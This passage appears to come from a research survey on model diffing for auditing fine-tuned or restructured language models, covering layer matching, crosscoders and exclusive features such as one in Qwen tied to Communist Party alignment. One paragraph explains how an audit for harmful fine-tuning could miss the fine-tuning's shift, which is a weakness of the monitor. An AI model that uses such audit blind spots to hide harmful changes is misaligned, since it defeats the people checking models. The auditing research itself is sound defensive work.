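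The seven models include Llama 3.1 8B and its two pruned descendants, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, so MATCHA has been tried on pruned models. But Sudakov and colleagues present their work as a study of independently trained models, and their overall results don't separate the pairs among these three Llama models from the rest. None of the seven models is deepened or upcycled.

The pruned Llamas would make a good test, because the true sources of their layers are known. Pairing by relative depth, for example, matches layer i of the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B with layer 2i of the 32-layer model. This pairing is right for only two layers, 0 and 10, according to the map that Zhang and Goldstein recovered.

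An earlier paper, *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025), uses optimal transport to find the layer map. Every source layer sends out the same total mass, and all target layers receive equal totals. This doesn't suit copied layers. In SOLAR, half of Mistral's layers have two descendants and half have one, but the method would have to assign each Mistral layer the equivalent of one and a half SOLAR layers.

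To look for harmful fine-tuning, an auditor could train a network to predict the derivative's activations from the base model's and study the errors. But the network may also learn the effects of the fine-tuning. ADL looks for a constant shift on ordinary text, and a network trained on ordinary text can easily learn to add that shift, which would remove it from the errors. It would be safer to train the network to predict the activations of a clean model with the same restructuring, if one exists.

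### Crosscoders

A crosscoder describes the activations of two models with one shared list of features. A feature is a pattern that ideally has a recognisable meaning, such as "text about cooking", and only a few are active at a time. If fᵢ is the strength of feature i on some token, the crosscoder approximates the two models' activations as

x_A ≈ Σ fᵢ · aᵢ and x_B ≈ Σ fᵢ · bᵢ

The vectors aᵢ and bᵢ can have different numbers of entries, so the models can have different widths. If bᵢ is close to zero, feature i belongs only to model A. These are the features an auditor would examine.

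Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss features exclusive to one model, because a feature that helps describe both models reduces the training error more. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserve some features for each model and fix their vectors for the other model at zero. They trained this version on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The two models split text into different tokens, so the researchers first had to align the tokens.

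Qwen's exclusive features included one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made Qwen's answers more like propaganda, and weakening it made Qwen more willing to discuss Tiananmen Square. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. A second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, revealed an unexpected feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright.

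Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screening. Results also varied between training runs with the same settings: the Communist Party feature appeared in all three, but the American one appeared in only two. In early experiments, the method worked poorly when comparing a base model with its own fine-tune, which is closer to what an auditor needs to do.

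Other crosscoders handle fine-tunes better. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports finding relevant features in all ten narrow fine-tunes tested, compared with six for an earlier design. The method uses the differences between the two models' activations, so it presumably needs matching channels, as ADL does.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares a small mixture of experts with a dense model. Both models had five layers and were trained on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories. The best crosscoder explained about 87% of the variation in the activations. It had 910 features exclusive to the mixture, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared by both.

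The shared features are hard to interpret. Chaudhari and colleagues first trained an ordinary crosscoder and found that many shared features had a cosine similarity near zero between their vectors in the two models. They concluded that the crosscoder overstated how much the models had in common. But they had trained the two models separately from scratch, so there was no reason for the channels to correspond, and even a truly shared feature could point in unrelated directions. Their preferred version forces some features to use the same vector in both models, which makes more sense for an upcycled model that has kept its parent's channels.

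Searches found no crosscoder trained on both a base model and a pruned, deepened or upcycled version of it, although one may exist. An upcycled model would be the easiest to start with, because its layers and channels usually still line up with the dense model's.
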